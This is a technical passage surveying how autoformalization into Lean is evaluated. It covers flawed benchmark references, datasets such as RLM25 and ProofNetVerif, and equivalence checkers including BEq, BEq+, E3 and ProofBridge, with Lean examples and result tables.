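*Ground False*, another 2026 audit, combined proof checks, a model judge and human review. Of 367 ProofNet references, it classed 104 as false and another 100 as unfaithful but not false, 56% in all. If correct candidates failed on all of those, a perfect system would score 44%. Different standards may explain part of the difference from the earlier 31.8%. A strict auditor would fail the Axler reference for its missing hypothesis, while a lenient one might accept it as a harmless generalization. The same procedure found between 4.8% and 60.0% of references unfaithful in six other benchmarks, so how carefully a particular set was prepared matters more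 than any average.

miniF2F is among the affected sets. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the English and the Lean for more than half of its problems. They noticed the trouble when they chained an autoformalizer to a prover and gave credit only if the proved theorem matched the English. Published accuracies were 97% for the translation step and 69% for the proving step, which would give about 67% if the two were independent. The best combination reached about 36%.

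### Sets for scoring a system

Three sets with different strengths appear in work on BEq and BEq+.

| Set | Pairs | Source of the English | Source of the references | Definitions outside Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet# | 371 | Undergraduate textbooks | Benchmark authors, corrected | No |
| RLM25 | 619 | Mathematicians' project documents | Lean code of six projects | Yes |
| Con-NF | 961 | A language model, from the Lean | Lean code of one project | Yes |

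ProofNet# tests whether a system can express standard mathematics with Mathlib's vocabulary. Its test half has only 186 exercises, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Some models have also seen the material. Lean Workbook trained a model on ProofNet and miniF2F while building its collection, so a good ProofNet# score from a model trained on Lean Workbook means little. In the chat thread, Alex Meiburg reported that ChatGPT could complete a ProofNet exercise almost word for word. Poiroux replied that the English comes from textbooks that any model may have read, and that the real problem would be a model that had memorized the Lean. In the formula above, such a model would have a high m on any uncorrected reference.

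RLM25 is closer to the work autoformalization is meant to help with. Its six projects use Lean blueprints, documents in which mathematicians state definitions and theorems in ordinary prose. Each statement is labelled with the name of its Lean counterpart. Poiroux and colleagues used a program to extract the prose and Lean statements, then paired them by label. If the Lean theorem is more general than the prose paired with it, a literal translation of the prose will fail the equivalence check.

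A theorem in such a project is hard to understand without the rest of its file, which contains local definitions, variables declared once for many theorems, and commands that shorten names. Poiroux and colleagues varied how much of the preceding file they gave the model. The table gives the percentage of translations that pass BEq+.

| Material in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llemma 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
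| Twelve worked examples, no file | 0.40 | 2.78 | 1.50 |
| The file up to the theorem | 18.67 | 22.15 | 20.64 |
| The same without proofs | 20.29 | 24.16 | 24.56 |
| The same without theorems or proofs | 6.60 | 13.82 | 17.20 |

The choice of prompt affects RLM25 scores far more than the choice of model, so a score cannot be interpreted unless the paper describes the context given to the model. Without the file, the set mostly tests whether a model can guess names it has not been given, but when the file is included, part of the score comes from imitation. Removing the earlier theorems lowers Llama 3's score by two thirds and GPT-4o's by less than a third, and Poiroux and colleagues suspect that those theorems serve as worked examples. A candidate modelled on those theorems is probably also closer in form to the reference, and therefore easier to prove equivalent.

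The projects became public between October 2023 and March 2024. Poiroux and colleagues note that this was after the announced training cutoffs of the models they tested, so those models are unlikely to have been trained on the references. Current models may well have been. RLM25 is easy to confuse with *RLMEval*, a related suite that Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak built from 613 theorems in six Lean projects. It tests proving and the translation of proofs, not the translation of statements alone.

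For Con-NF, Liu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from the 961 Lean theorems and having a language model describe each in English. Any mismatch is therefore a mistake in the English rather than in the reference, but a system that translates the mistaken English faithfully still fails. Because the model wrote the English from the Lean, Con-NF also doesn't test how well a system handles the omissions and ambiguities of mathematicians' own prose.

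It is useful for testing whether a system can find and use unfamiliar definitions, so RAutoformalizer's lookup of definitions helps mainly here, as Liu and colleagues found. The share of theorems with at least one translation that passes BEq in eight attempts rose from 4.58% for the best earlier system to 16.86% for RAutoformalizer. On ProofNet, where most definitions are familiar, it rose from 12.83% to 18.18%.

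### ProofNetVerif

Testing a measure rather than a system requires pairs that people have labelled. ProofNetVerif, the largest such set described here, has 3,752 rows, each with an exercise in English, a reference, a model-generated candidate, and a label. Poiroux and colleagues took the labels from their own manual evaluations of the models in their study. They judged 1,142 candidates equivalent to the English and the other 2,610 not equivalent, so a program that rejected every candidate would match 69.6% of the labels.

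The rows are not fully independent. ProofNet has 371 exercises, with about ten candidates each, so one odd reference can cause ten wrong verdicts. The candidates also come from models from 2024 or earlier, whose typical mistakes may differ from those of current systems.

The annotators compared the candidate with the English, whereas BEq and BEq+ compare it with the reference. If the reference is wrong, even a flawless equivalence checker will be charged with a false rejection when it rejects a faithful candidate, and with a false acceptance when it accepts a candidate that has the same mistake as the reference.

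The two questions can also have different answers when the reference is correct. For example, two of the translations of "f is a constant function" differ only when the domain and codomain are empty. An annotator could reasonably label both as faithful, although neither the typecheck nor any proof could show that they are equivalent.

### The relabelled test split

Li and colleagues used the test split of ProofNetVerif to compare BEq+ with SemantEq-Eval, their own program for finding equivalence proofs. Because they wanted to measure equivalence with the reference, they reviewed the pairs labelled "equivalent" and changed 102 of the 471 labels to "not equivalent". They did not change any labels from "not equivalent" to "equivalent".

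Of the 102, 88 were reviewed because the paper's own programs had failed on them. No configuration of SemantEq-Eval had accepted the pair, and SemantEq-ProofAudit, which inspects proofs written by a language model, had certified at most one of the two directions. Screening by a language model and manual rulings identified the other 14. A person made every final decision.

Reviewing labels in this way is reasonable. A failed proof search helps identify which labels to check, and many of the changed labels were not necessarily mistakes, because the original annotators were answering a different question. The most common defect in the relabelled pairs was an extra claim in one of the statements, which a tired reader can easily miss.

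But the selection favours the program under test. Some pairs that SemantEq-Eval had rejected lost their "equivalent" label and no longer count as false rejections, while no pair it had accepted lost its label. Its recall therefore rises from 51.4% to 65.6%, although the program is unchanged. A mislabelled pair that it had accepted was less likely to be noticed, and reviewing pairs labelled "equivalent" cannot reveal good translations labelled "not equivalent".

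Li and colleagues answer that they report both sets of labels and that the published labels give the same ranking. This is convincing for the ranking. SemantEq-Eval finds 12 more equivalent pairs than BEq+ by the published labels and 14 more by the revised ones, and the revised labels raise the recall of BEq+ almost as much as that of SemantEq-Eval. The level of recall is far less certain than the ranking, so anyone quoting a recall figure should say which labels it is based on.

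The selection has a greater effect on another claim, in which Li and colleagues report that SemantEq-ProofAudit accepts none of 104 non-equivalent pairs. These are the 102 relabelled pairs and two others. Of the 104, 88 came up for review partly because SemantEq-ProofAudit had not certified them in both directions, so the absence of false acceptances among those 88 follows largely from how they were chosen. A fairer test would have people review a random sample of all pairs, including those the program accepts, without seeing its verdicts.

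### Lean and Mathlib versions

Li and colleagues scored 1,303 of the 1,452 pairs in the test split. The other 149 no longer elaborate on the newer versions of Lean and Mathlib that the team used, although ProofNet# typechecks on Lean versions from 4.7.0 to 4.16.0-rc2. Mathlib changes daily, and renaming a definition is enough to break a statement that uses it.

Updates can also change the form of a reference without breaking it. When ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so the reference for an exercise in Rudin's analysis textbook spelled out the definition as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. ProofNet# uses `Perfect`, which Mathlib had since added. A mathematician would use the two interchangeably, but as Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent. A candidate with the old wording now needs a longer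 equivalence proof, which a limited search may not find.

The checker's results can also change with the Lean version. Li and colleagues ran BEq+ on 407 equivalent pairs under Lean 4.8 and again under the newer version they used, changing only what was needed to make it run. It accepted 61.4% of the pairs under Lean 4.8 and 60.2% under the newer version, a difference of five pairs. That is small, but some published differences between systems are no larger.

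It is safest to keep the Lean and Mathlib versions on which the references typecheck, and to tell the systems being scored which versions they are. Otherwise a system trained on a newer library loses marks for using current names. RLM25 needs several installations because its projects use Lean versions from 4.7.0-rc2 to 4.14.0-rc3. Published scores should also be accompanied by the exact copy of the benchmark used, or a reference to it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues scanned seven variants of miniF2F, found 0 to 13 certified defects in each, and observe that papers often don't specify which variant was used.

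By default, Lean turns some undeclared names into variables, which is how `pi` became an arbitrary number in the sin(π/12) example. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend `set_option autoImplicit false`, which makes such a statement fail the typecheck. They also recommend publishing benchmark statements with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, so that no prover can cite an unproved statement as a fact. But an equivalence check has to cite its unproved antecedent as a fact, so a program that reads `proof_wanted` references must first turn them back into theorems closed with `sorry`.

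## Checking equivalence with a language model as prover: BEq

Liu and colleagues define Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence (BEq) as a relation between statements. Their program approximates this relation by searching for the two proofs, first with Lean's library search and then with a language model.

### The definition

Let P and Q be two statements that typecheck, and let A be a set of allowed transformations. Write U(Q, A) for the set of all statements that transformations in A can produce from Q, and P ≡ Q for definitional equality. A restricted transformation function T tries to turn Q into P:

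T(Q | P, A) = a statement in U(Q, A) that is definitionally equal to P, if there is one, and ⊥ otherwise.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a dummy that is not definitionally equal to any valid statement. Implication in one direction is then

P ← Q if and only if P ≡ T(Q | P, A),

and BEq requires both directions:

P ~ Q if and only if P ← Q and Q ← P.

If A is empty, Q can't be transformed, so each direction requires P ≡ Q and BEq is the same as definitional equality. Adding transformations to A can make BEq relate more pairs, but never fewer.

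In Lean the transformations are tactics. Tactics act on goals rather than statements, but a goal with assumptions H₁, …, Hₙ and conclusion C has the same content as the statement "if H₁ and … and Hₙ, then C", so Liu and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable. Their program leaves Q unchanged and works backward from P, applying tactics until what remains can be proved using Q. Any permitted proof of P that uses Q therefore counts as a transformation of Q into P.

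### An equivalence relation in theory

Liu and colleagues wanted BEq to be an equivalence relation, so it had to be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. It is reflexive because P ≡ P, and symmetric because the definition requires both directions. To see that it is transitive, suppose n tactics turn a third statement S into Q and m tactics turn Q into P. Running the n tactics and then the m tactics turns S into P, and the same argument works in reverse.

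This argument allows proofs of any length, whereas the program samples only eight or sixteen proofs from a model. The model's prompt contains P and S but not Q, so to use Q the model would have to state it as an intermediate claim, prove it from S, and then prove P from it. The model can easily prove each step when given it separately but fail to prove P from S, so the program may accept P with Q and Q with S but reject P with S. A candidate can therefore pass against one version of a reference and fail against an equivalent version. Sorting many candidates into groups with BEq may also produce different groups depending on which pairs the program compares.

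A deeper problem with removing the limit is that BEq would become far too permissive. One of the permitted tactics, `exact`, finishes a goal with any correct proof term, however long, so `exact` alone can prove everything provable in Lean. With no limit on length or attempts, BEq would certainly be transitive, but it would be nearly the same as provable equivalence. The program is strict because it allows only short proofs and few attempts and uses a fairly weak model. The list of tactics mostly affects which proofs are easy to find.

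### The even-order group, in both directions

The two versions of the even-order group theorem, `sP` with a remainder and `sQ` with `Even`, show how the program runs. For the direction sP ← sQ, it writes this file, up to the last `by`:

```lean
import Mathlib
open Fintype

theorem sQ {G : Type*} [Fintype G] [Group G]
    (hEven : Even (card G)) :
    ∃ (x : G), x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by
  sorry

theorem sP {G : Type*} [Fintype G] [Group G]
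    (h : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by
  have hG : Even (card G) := by exact?
  exact sQ hG
```

The last two lines are the proof the prover has to find. It first tries `exact?` on the whole goal. The conclusions of `sP` and `sQ` match, so `exact?` can propose `sQ`, but it then needs a proof that the order is even. It looks for one only among the current assumptions, and `h` is about a remainder, so the search fails.

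In the proof above, the `have` line states the missing fact as a smaller goal, which `exact?` can prove with Mathlib's lemma `Nat.even_iff`. Since `exact` accepts a term only if its type is definitionally equal to the goal, the final line makes the comparison written as ≡ in the definition.

For the other direction, `sP` ends in `sorry` and `sQ` is the goal. The proof mirrors the one that Liu and colleagues print:

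```lean
  have h : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0 := by exact?
  exact sP h
```

Here `exact?` uses the same lemma the other way round, and the pair passes.

A proof counts only if it uses the antecedent. Poiroux and colleagues explain that `exact?` is useful in such checks because it can match the goal to the antecedent and fill in variables and hypotheses. But it also searches the whole library, so it can prove the goal without the antecedent. Li and colleagues point out that BEq enforces the requirement only by looking for the antecedent's name in the text of the proof, and that a proof can mention a theorem without needing it.

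### What the model may write

The model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-20B, may use eleven tactics:

| Tactic | Effect |
|---|---|
| `exact` | Finishes the goal with a given proof term |
| `exact?` | Searches the library and the assumptions for such a term |
| `apply` | Uses a theorem whose conclusion matches the goal, and leaves its hypotheses as new goals |
| `have` | States and proves an intermediate fact |
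| `intro`, `intros` | Move "for all" variables and "if" clauses from the goal into the assumptions |
| `cases'` | Takes apart an assumption such as "A and B" |
| `constructor` | Splits a goal such as "A and B" |
| `use` | Supplies the object for a "there exists" goal |
| `rw` | Rewrites the goal with an equation or an "if and only if" |
| `ext` | Proves two functions or sets equal element by element |

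These tactics mostly rearrange a statement or look something up. The list leaves out `simp`, which applies many library simplifications at once, and all of Lean's arithmetic solvers.

The model's prompt contains the list, an instruction to use the antecedent at least once, and five worked examples. Four of the five proofs are one line long. In one of these, the antecedent states that no rational number x satisfies x² = 12, and the goal is to show that q² ≠ 12 for a given rational q. Another combines separate hypotheses, such as p < q and q < r, into the single hypothesis "p < q and q < r" that the antecedent requires. The fifth example is the even-order pair, in the first of the two directions above, so the figure that illustrates BEq is not evidence of what the model can do unaided.

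By default, the program takes eight proofs from a beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial outputs in parallel and returns the best complete ones. In principle, beam search gives the same proofs on every run. The program can instead sample at a temperature above 0, picking each token at random in proportion to its temperature-adjusted probability. With either method, one valid proof that uses the antecedent is enough.

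### Tuning on the 200 pairs

Liu and colleagues chose these settings by testing variants on the 200 expert-labelled ProofNet pairs, 70 of them equivalent. They compared four lists of tactics. The first has only `exact`, `exact?` and `have`. The second is the list of eleven. The third adds 17 more tactics, including proof by contradiction and `convert`, which accepts a near match to the goal and leaves the differences to prove. The fourth allows every tactic. The table shows how many pairs each version accepted when it required proofs in both directions, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

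| Allowed tactics | Good pairs, `exact?` alone | Good pairs, 1 model attempt | Good pairs, 16 attempts | Bad pairs, 16 attempts, beam search | Bad pairs, 16 attempts, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 47 | 50 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 48 | 51 | 0 | 3 |

The counts of good pairs come from beam search, but after sixteen attempts random sampling gives the same ones.

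The language model adds little to BEq's recall. `exact?` alone accepts 47 of the 70 equivalent pairs (67.14%). Sixteen attempts by the model with the eleven tactics raise this to 51 pairs (72.86%), and the first attempt finds three of the extra four. Someone without a graphics card could drop the model and lose about 6 percentage points of recall. The gain is small partly because the model is a weak prover. BEq misses 19 equivalent pairs, ten of them because the model does not find a proof that exists.

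Allowing all tactics instead of only the eleven left the number of good pairs accepted on this sample at 51. With sampling at temperature 0.7, it also let in three bad pairs, which lowered precision from 100% to 94.44%. Lean verified those proofs, so the three pairs are provably equivalent, but the experts judged that the two statements in each pair do not make the same claim. With eight attempts, there was only one such pair. More attempts, more randomness in sampling and stronger tactics all help the prover with bad pairs as well as good ones.

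Beam search accepted no bad pairs even when the model could use every tactic. This is probably because its sixteen proofs tend to be nearly identical, while random sampling tries more unusual proofs.

Requiring a proof in only one direction has a far larger effect than any of this. With `exact?` alone, a one-way check accepts 48 good pairs and 16 bad ones. With the eleven tactics and sixteen attempts from beam search, it accepts 56 good pairs and 22 bad ones. Across all settings, it accepts between 16 and 26 bad pairs. Such pairs are common because a typical translation error makes a statement stronger or weaker. For example, a candidate that drops a hypothesis implies the reference but doesn't follow from it.

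The one-way check would give a more accurate overall score on this sample. It accepts 78 of the 200 candidates, or 39%, while the experts accept 35% and the two-way check only 25.5%. The one-way score is close to the experts' because its 14 false rejections happen to offset most of its 22 false acceptances. For a system that often drops hypotheses, the one-way score would be much too high.

Liu and colleagues tuned BEq on the same pairs they used for their headline result, which can make a method look better than it is. The risk seems small here, because 37 of the 40 two-way settings that call the model accept no bad pair, so perfect precision did not depend on a lucky choice of setting. They also had people check 302 further ProofNet translations from three versions of RAutoformalizer. BEq accepted 76 of the 108 good ones (70% recall) and none of the 194 bad ones. But these translations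 come from one family of models and one benchmark, so they show little about how BEq handles other systems' mistakes.

### ProofBridge: one proof of "if and only if"

Jana and colleagues use a similar check, which they call semantic correctness, to score ProofBridge, a system that translates a theorem together with its proof. The check puts both statements into a single theorem, "candidate ↔ reference", rather than assuming one with `sorry` and proving the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than BEq's, has up to five attempts to prove the theorem.

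In Lean, two propositions are equal exactly when each implies the other, so Jana and colleagues treat the task as proving an equality. They want definitional equality plus a "bounded" amount of further proof. The model therefore tries the following steps:

1. `rfl`, which succeeds if the two sides are definitionally equal.
2. `simp` without arguments, which simplifies using only the facts that Mathlib marks for routine use.
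3. `ring`, which proves polynomial identities such as x · x = x².
4. A step-by-step proof of each direction, for statements that differ in their auxiliary variables.

Jana and colleagues expect `rfl` to settle most cases. That would be optimistic on ProofNet, where definitional equality accepted only eight of the 70 good translations in Liu and colleagues' sample. An online summary, *ProofBridge Auto-Formalization of Natural Language Proofs in Lean via Joint Embeddings*, lists `constructor`, `intro` and `nlinarith` (a solver for nonlinear inequalities) for the last step.

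An auxiliary variable is a name for a quantity that the statement could also write out. Take the claim that a cube with side 2 has volume 8. One version names the volume v, and the other does not:

```lean
example : (∀ s v : ℝ, s = 2 → v = s ^ 3 → v = 8) ↔
    (∀ s : ℝ, s = 2 → s ^ 3 = 8) := by
  constructor
  · intro h s hs
    exact h s _ hs rfl
  · intro h s v hs hv
    rw [hv]
    exact h s hs
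```

The first half of the proof chooses s³ as the value of v, and the second replaces v by s³. Both use only tactics from BEq's list, although Jana and colleagues claim that these tactics are not expressive enough for such pairs. Their claim is fairer for pairs whose proofs need arithmetic. If the first version also assumed v > 0, for example, the first half would have to prove s³ > 0. BEq's list has no arithmetic tactics, so its model would have to find the right lemma by name or through `exact?`.

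The limit on tactics is only an instruction in Gemini's prompt. Lean cannot enforce it, because the kernel receives only the finished proof term. Gemini breaks this limit in the equivalence proof that Jana and colleagues print. The problem asks for n, given that a point lies at distance √n from the origin. The reference concludes that n = 52, while the candidate leaves out n and concludes that the distance is √52. To prove them equivalent, Gemini uses two arithmetic tactics, `positivity` and `norm_num`, and calls `simp` with arguments. Jana and colleagues say they classify a pair as a mismatch if it needs `simp` with arguments, so this pair should have failed by their own rule. BEq's paper also describes its list of allowed tactics as part of the prompt. For either check, a program could enforce the limit by rejecting proofs that contain other tactics.

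For the same problem, the check rejected another model's candidate. The proof search likely failed because the candidate makes n a natural number, whereas the reference allows any nonnegative real. To derive the reference from the candidate, the prover would first have to show that n is a whole number, which amounts to solving the problem. Jana and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the candidate assuming that a suitable point exists, while the reference takes the point as a variable. But "if there is an x with property F, then C" and "for every x, if x has property F, then C" are logically equivalent, and the proof takes a few lines. A failed search doesn't show why it failed, so explanations added afterwards can be wrong.

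Lean checks every equivalence proof, but this doesn't justify Jana and colleagues' description of their measure as conservative rather than prone to false acceptances. They apply it only to candidates that come with a complete, valid proof, so every candidate they score is a theorem. If the reference is also a theorem, the two are provably equivalent whatever they mean. Only the limits on the proof search can then cause a rejection, and the limit on tactics depends on Gemini following its instructions.

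The limits had some effect. With 32 attempts per problem, ProofBridge produced at least one theorem with a valid proof for 233 of 244 miniF2F problems. For 153 of those problems, at least one such theorem also passed the equivalence check. But a different prompt could change the second number considerably. When Li and colleagues asked a language model for equivalence proofs and required only that they compile, it proved both directions for about two in five non-equivalent pairs.

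## Checking equivalence with fixed proof scripts: BEq+ and related programs

For most of the pairs that BEq accepts, `exact?` alone can prove equivalence without the language model. A check without a model runs on an ordinary processor, and it should give the same verdict each time on the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) also argue in *ITPEVAL* that a model inside the scoring program would add a second source of variation to the results of their benchmark, which compares language models.

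### E3, a check for Euclidean geometry

E3, the Euclidean Equivalence Engine, came out a few months before BEq and works only for plane geometry. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to score translations on LeanEuclid, the paper's benchmark of 173 theorems. Of these, 48 come from the first book of Euclid's *Elements* and 125 from UniGeo, a large collection of geometry problems.

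The references use Lean but not Mathlib's geometry. Murphy and colleagues wrote them in a version of System E, a formal system that Avigad, Dean and Mumma published in 2009 to model how Euclid reasons with diagrams. Euclid's first proposition says that one can construct an equilateral triangle on any given segment. In LeanEuclid it reads:

```lean
theorem proposition_1 : ∀ (a b : Point) (AB : Line),
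  distinctPointsOnLine a b AB →
  ∃ c : Point, |(c--a)| = |(a--b)| ∧ |(c--b)| = |(a--b)|
```

Here `|(c--a)|` is the length of the segment from c to a. Nearly all theorems in the system have the form "given some points, lines and circles with certain properties, there are others with certain further properties."

E3 compares the two statements using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a list of formulas can all be true at once. Such solvers have built-in procedures for real numbers, which are useful for lengths, angles and areas. To test whether the reference implies the candidate, E3 sends the solver the rules of geometry, the reference, and the negation of the candidate. If the solver finds that these can't all be true, the implication holds. E3 then tests the other direction, and accepts the candidate only if both tests succeed. It also checks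 whether the candidate contradicts itself. A contradictory candidate implies everything, so without this check it would look like one that is merely too strong.

The references are all theorems, so with every rule of System E available, a perfect solver would find any two of them equivalent. E3 avoids this by leaving out most of the rules that create new objects. For equivalence checks it keeps nine simple ones, such as drawing a line through two points or picking a point between two others. None of the nine draws a circle, and Euclid's proof of the first proposition needs two circles to construct the third corner of the triangle. The solver can therefore get that corner only from the statement it is allowed to assume. Any two theorems that follow from the permitted rules alone still count as equivalent.

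When the exact check fails, E3 has an approximate mode that measures how close the candidate came. It pairs up the variables of the two statements, then tries to prove each hypothesis and each part of the conclusion separately. There are too many pairings to try, so it ranks them by textual similarity and keeps the best few. This works only if both statements have the same number of variables. In one test, GPT-4 translated 43 propositions from the *Elements* and E3 accepted seven. Only ten of the 36 rejected had the right variables for the approximate mode, and for five of those the solver could prove more than 90% of the parts.

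The two directions are informative even without the approximate mode. In an earlier run, E3 rejected 67 of GPT-4's candidates. For 31 of them, it could prove only that the reference implies the candidate, for 15 only the reverse, and for 21 neither direction.

Murphy and colleagues checked 86 of E3's verdicts by hand. All 16 candidates that E3 had accepted were correct, but it had wrongly rejected three of the other 70, so it accepted 16 of the 19 correct translations (84%). This recall is higher than BEq's on ProofNet, though 19 translations is a small sample and the language of points, lines and circles allows less variation than Mathlib does. Elsewhere in the experiments, they found one candidate that was provably equivalent to its reference but that a reader would probably not call a faithful translation.

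Two obstacles limit wider use of E3. Lean can't fully certify the solver's answers, so users have to trust the solver instead of relying on a proof checked by Lean's kernel. More importantly, somebody has to write down a complete set of rules for the subject and decide which of them count as obvious. This takes only a few pages for System E, but nobody could do it for all of Mathlib. Murphy and colleagues think similar tools are possible in other fields if a suitable formal theory exists.

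Later work on geometry has moved to Mathlib and tests translations by trying to prove or refute them. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 translations of olympiad problems this way. Its program proved 29 and found counterexamples to the other 14, then proved those too after experts had repaired them. A counterexample to the translation of a true theorem shows, without a reference, that the translation is wrong. A proof is weaker evidence that a translation is right, because a mistranslation can also be true.

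### BEq_L and BEq+

For general mathematics in Lean, Poiroux and colleagues wrote two checks that replace BEq's model with fixed proof scripts. The simpler one, BEq_L, runs `exact?` once in each direction and accepts a proof only if it uses the assumed statement.

BEq+ starts with the same search and goes on if it fails. To derive a goal from an antecedent, it takes these steps and stops at the first success:

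1. Run `exact?` and accept the result if it uses the antecedent.
2. Match the antecedent's conclusion to the goal with `apply` or `convert`, then prove whatever is left over with `tauto`, `simp_all_arith!`, `noncomm_ring` and `exact?`, repeated as needed.
3. Introduce the antecedent's conclusion as a new fact with `have`, prove that its hypotheses hold, and use the new fact to finish the goal.

If all three fail, the direction fails. Several of these tactics are not on BEq's list:

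| Tactic | Effect |
|---|---|
| `convert` | Uses a theorem whose conclusion nearly matches the goal, and leaves the differences as new goals |
| `tauto` | Takes apart "and", "or", "if and only if" and "there exists", then finishes by simple logic |
| `simp_all_arith!` | Simplifies the goal and all assumptions, using each to simplify the others, and normalizes linear arithmetic |
| `noncomm_ring` | Proves algebraic identities in rings where a · b and b · a may differ |
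| `apply_rules` | Applies the theorems on a given list again and again until nothing is left to prove |

The even-order group theorem shows what the second step adds. Take `sQ`, which assumes `Even (card G)`, as the antecedent and `sP`, which assumes that the order leaves remainder 0 on division by 2, as the goal. BEq_L rejects the pair, because `exact?` fails on the whole goal, but BEq+ continues. In this listing the comments show the assumption and what remains to be proved after the `⊢` sign:

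```lean
-- h : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0
-- ⊢ ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹
exact?        -- step 1 fails, and the goal stays the same
apply sQ      -- step 2: the conclusions match
-- h : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0
-- ⊢ Even (Fintype.card G)
exact?        -- finds Nat.even_iff.mpr h
-- no goals left
```

The listing omits three tactics that this pair doesn't need, `tauto`, `simp_all_arith!` and `noncomm_ring`, which the script tries before the last `exact?`. In the other direction, `apply sP` leaves the goal `Fintype.card G % 2 = 0`, and `exact?` proves it from the assumption `Even (card G)` with the same library lemma.

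BEq's language model had to generate the line `have hG : Even (card G)` without being given the missing fact. `apply` works backward from the conclusion, so Lean produces that fact as a new goal. The second `exact?` may then use any theorem in the library, because `apply` has already put the antecedent into the proof. BEq+ follows this order throughout. It permits the strong tactics that BEq leaves out, but mostly to finish the proof after the antecedent has been used.

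`apply` fails if the two conclusions differ in form, and then `convert` may help. Suppose the antecedent's conclusion is x · y = 1 and the goal is y · x = 1. If `convert` compares only the two sides of the equations, it leaves y · x = x · y to prove, which follows from a library theorem. If it goes deeper and compares the factors, it leaves y = x, which is usually false. BEq+ tries depths from 0 to 5, so nobody has to choose the depth in advance.

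The third step works forward from the candidate's conclusion to the goal. Suppose the reference and the candidate both assume 0 < x, but the reference concludes x < 1 and the candidate concludes "0 < x and x < 1". To derive the reference from the candidate, `have` adds the candidate's whole conclusion as a fact, `apply_rules` proves that fact from the candidate, and `tauto` uses it to prove the goal, x < 1.

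### What the extra steps gain

In a preprint of their paper, Poiroux and colleagues ran BEq_L and BEq+ on ProofNetVerif. BEq+ had higher recall than BEq_L (48.3% versus 30.9%) but lower precision (98.0% versus 100%). BEq_L accepted about 350 of the 1,142 good translations, while BEq+ accepted about 550, along with about 11 bad ones. BEq+ typically accepts bad translations because a tactic such as `simp` can prove one statement too easily once the script has assumed the other.

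Both checks do much worse on long statements. The table splits the pairs by reference length into three groups of about 1,250 each. BEq_L has 100% precision in every group.

| Length of the reference | BEq_L recall | BEq+ recall | BEq+ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 115 characters | 39.9% | 62.5% | 97.1% |
| 115 to 165 characters | 28.2% | 41.0% | 99.2% |
| Over 165 characters | 17.2% | 29.6% | 100% |
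| All | 30.9% | 48.3% | 98.0% |

A long statement usually has more hypotheses, and after `apply` each one becomes a separate goal that the script has to prove. If the script could prove each goal with a probability of 90%, it would prove all six goals of a statement with six hypotheses only 53% of the time. BEq+ scores on two benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly if their statements differ in length, because a system that translated short and long statements equally well would still score much lower on the long ones.

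Poiroux and colleagues think BEq+ is very likely better than BEq. On Liu and colleagues' sample, BEq's language model added only about 6 percentage points of recall, less than BEq+ gains from its extra steps. But the two gains were measured on different pairs. `exact?` alone finds 67% of the good translations in Liu and colleagues' sample and 31% in the set used for BEq+. Part of the reason may be that one of the two systems behind Liu and colleagues' sample received the correct list of definitions for each problem, which would bring its candidates closer to the references. A fairer comparison is the share of the good pairs missed by `exact?` that each method recovers, which is 4 of 23 (17%) for BEq's model and about 200 of 790 (25%) for BEq+. This still favours BEq+, but by less, and with only 23 pairs on one side it isn't conclusive. BEq+ does have the clear practical advantage of not needing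 a graphics card.

Because BEq+ requires less computation, Poiroux and colleagues could run much larger experiments. They had small models produce up to 1,000 candidates for each of about 185 exercises and used BEq+ to score the candidates that typechecked. The share of exercises with at least one passing candidate rose from 4.11% with a single attempt to 40.54% with 1,000, though with so many attempts even rare false acceptances can inflate this share.

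BEq+ takes too much computation for some uses, such as sorting many candidates into groups of equivalent statements in order to pick one from the largest group. This requires comparing candidates with each other rather than with one reference, so 50 candidates make up to 1,225 pairs and 1,000 make almost 500,000. An experiment with this method therefore stopped at 50 candidates per exercise. The method selected no better than choosing the candidate whose text most resembles the others.

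Because BEq+ has a recall of 48.3%, its scores are normally well below the true accuracy, although the published version of the paper reports that they correlate strongly with human judgment. A single rejection by BEq+ is very weak evidence about that candidate. Of the about 3,190 pairs it rejects on ProofNetVerif, about 590, or 18%, are good translations.

### ITPEval: translations between proof assistants

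In ITPEval, Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to translating formal statements from one proof assistant to another. Language models translate among Lean 4, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Because the input is already formal, the models don't have to resolve ambiguous English, but they still have to express the statement using another system's library.

The equivalence check covers Lean translations of 316 miniF2F problems that exist in all four systems, using each problem's existing Lean version as the reference. For each direction, the program runs a fixed sequence of tactics, starting with `exact?`, whose proof counts only if it names the antecedent. The rest follow BEq's list. Wu and colleagues set up each tactic so that it can succeed only by using the antecedent. Unlike BEq+'s sequence, this one has no simplifier or arithmetic tactics.

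Five models translated each problem from the other three systems, which makes 948 attempts per model.

| Model | Typecheck | Pass in both directions | Passing share of well-formed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 62 | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | 37 | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 62 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 10 | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| All | 322 | 174 | 54.0% |

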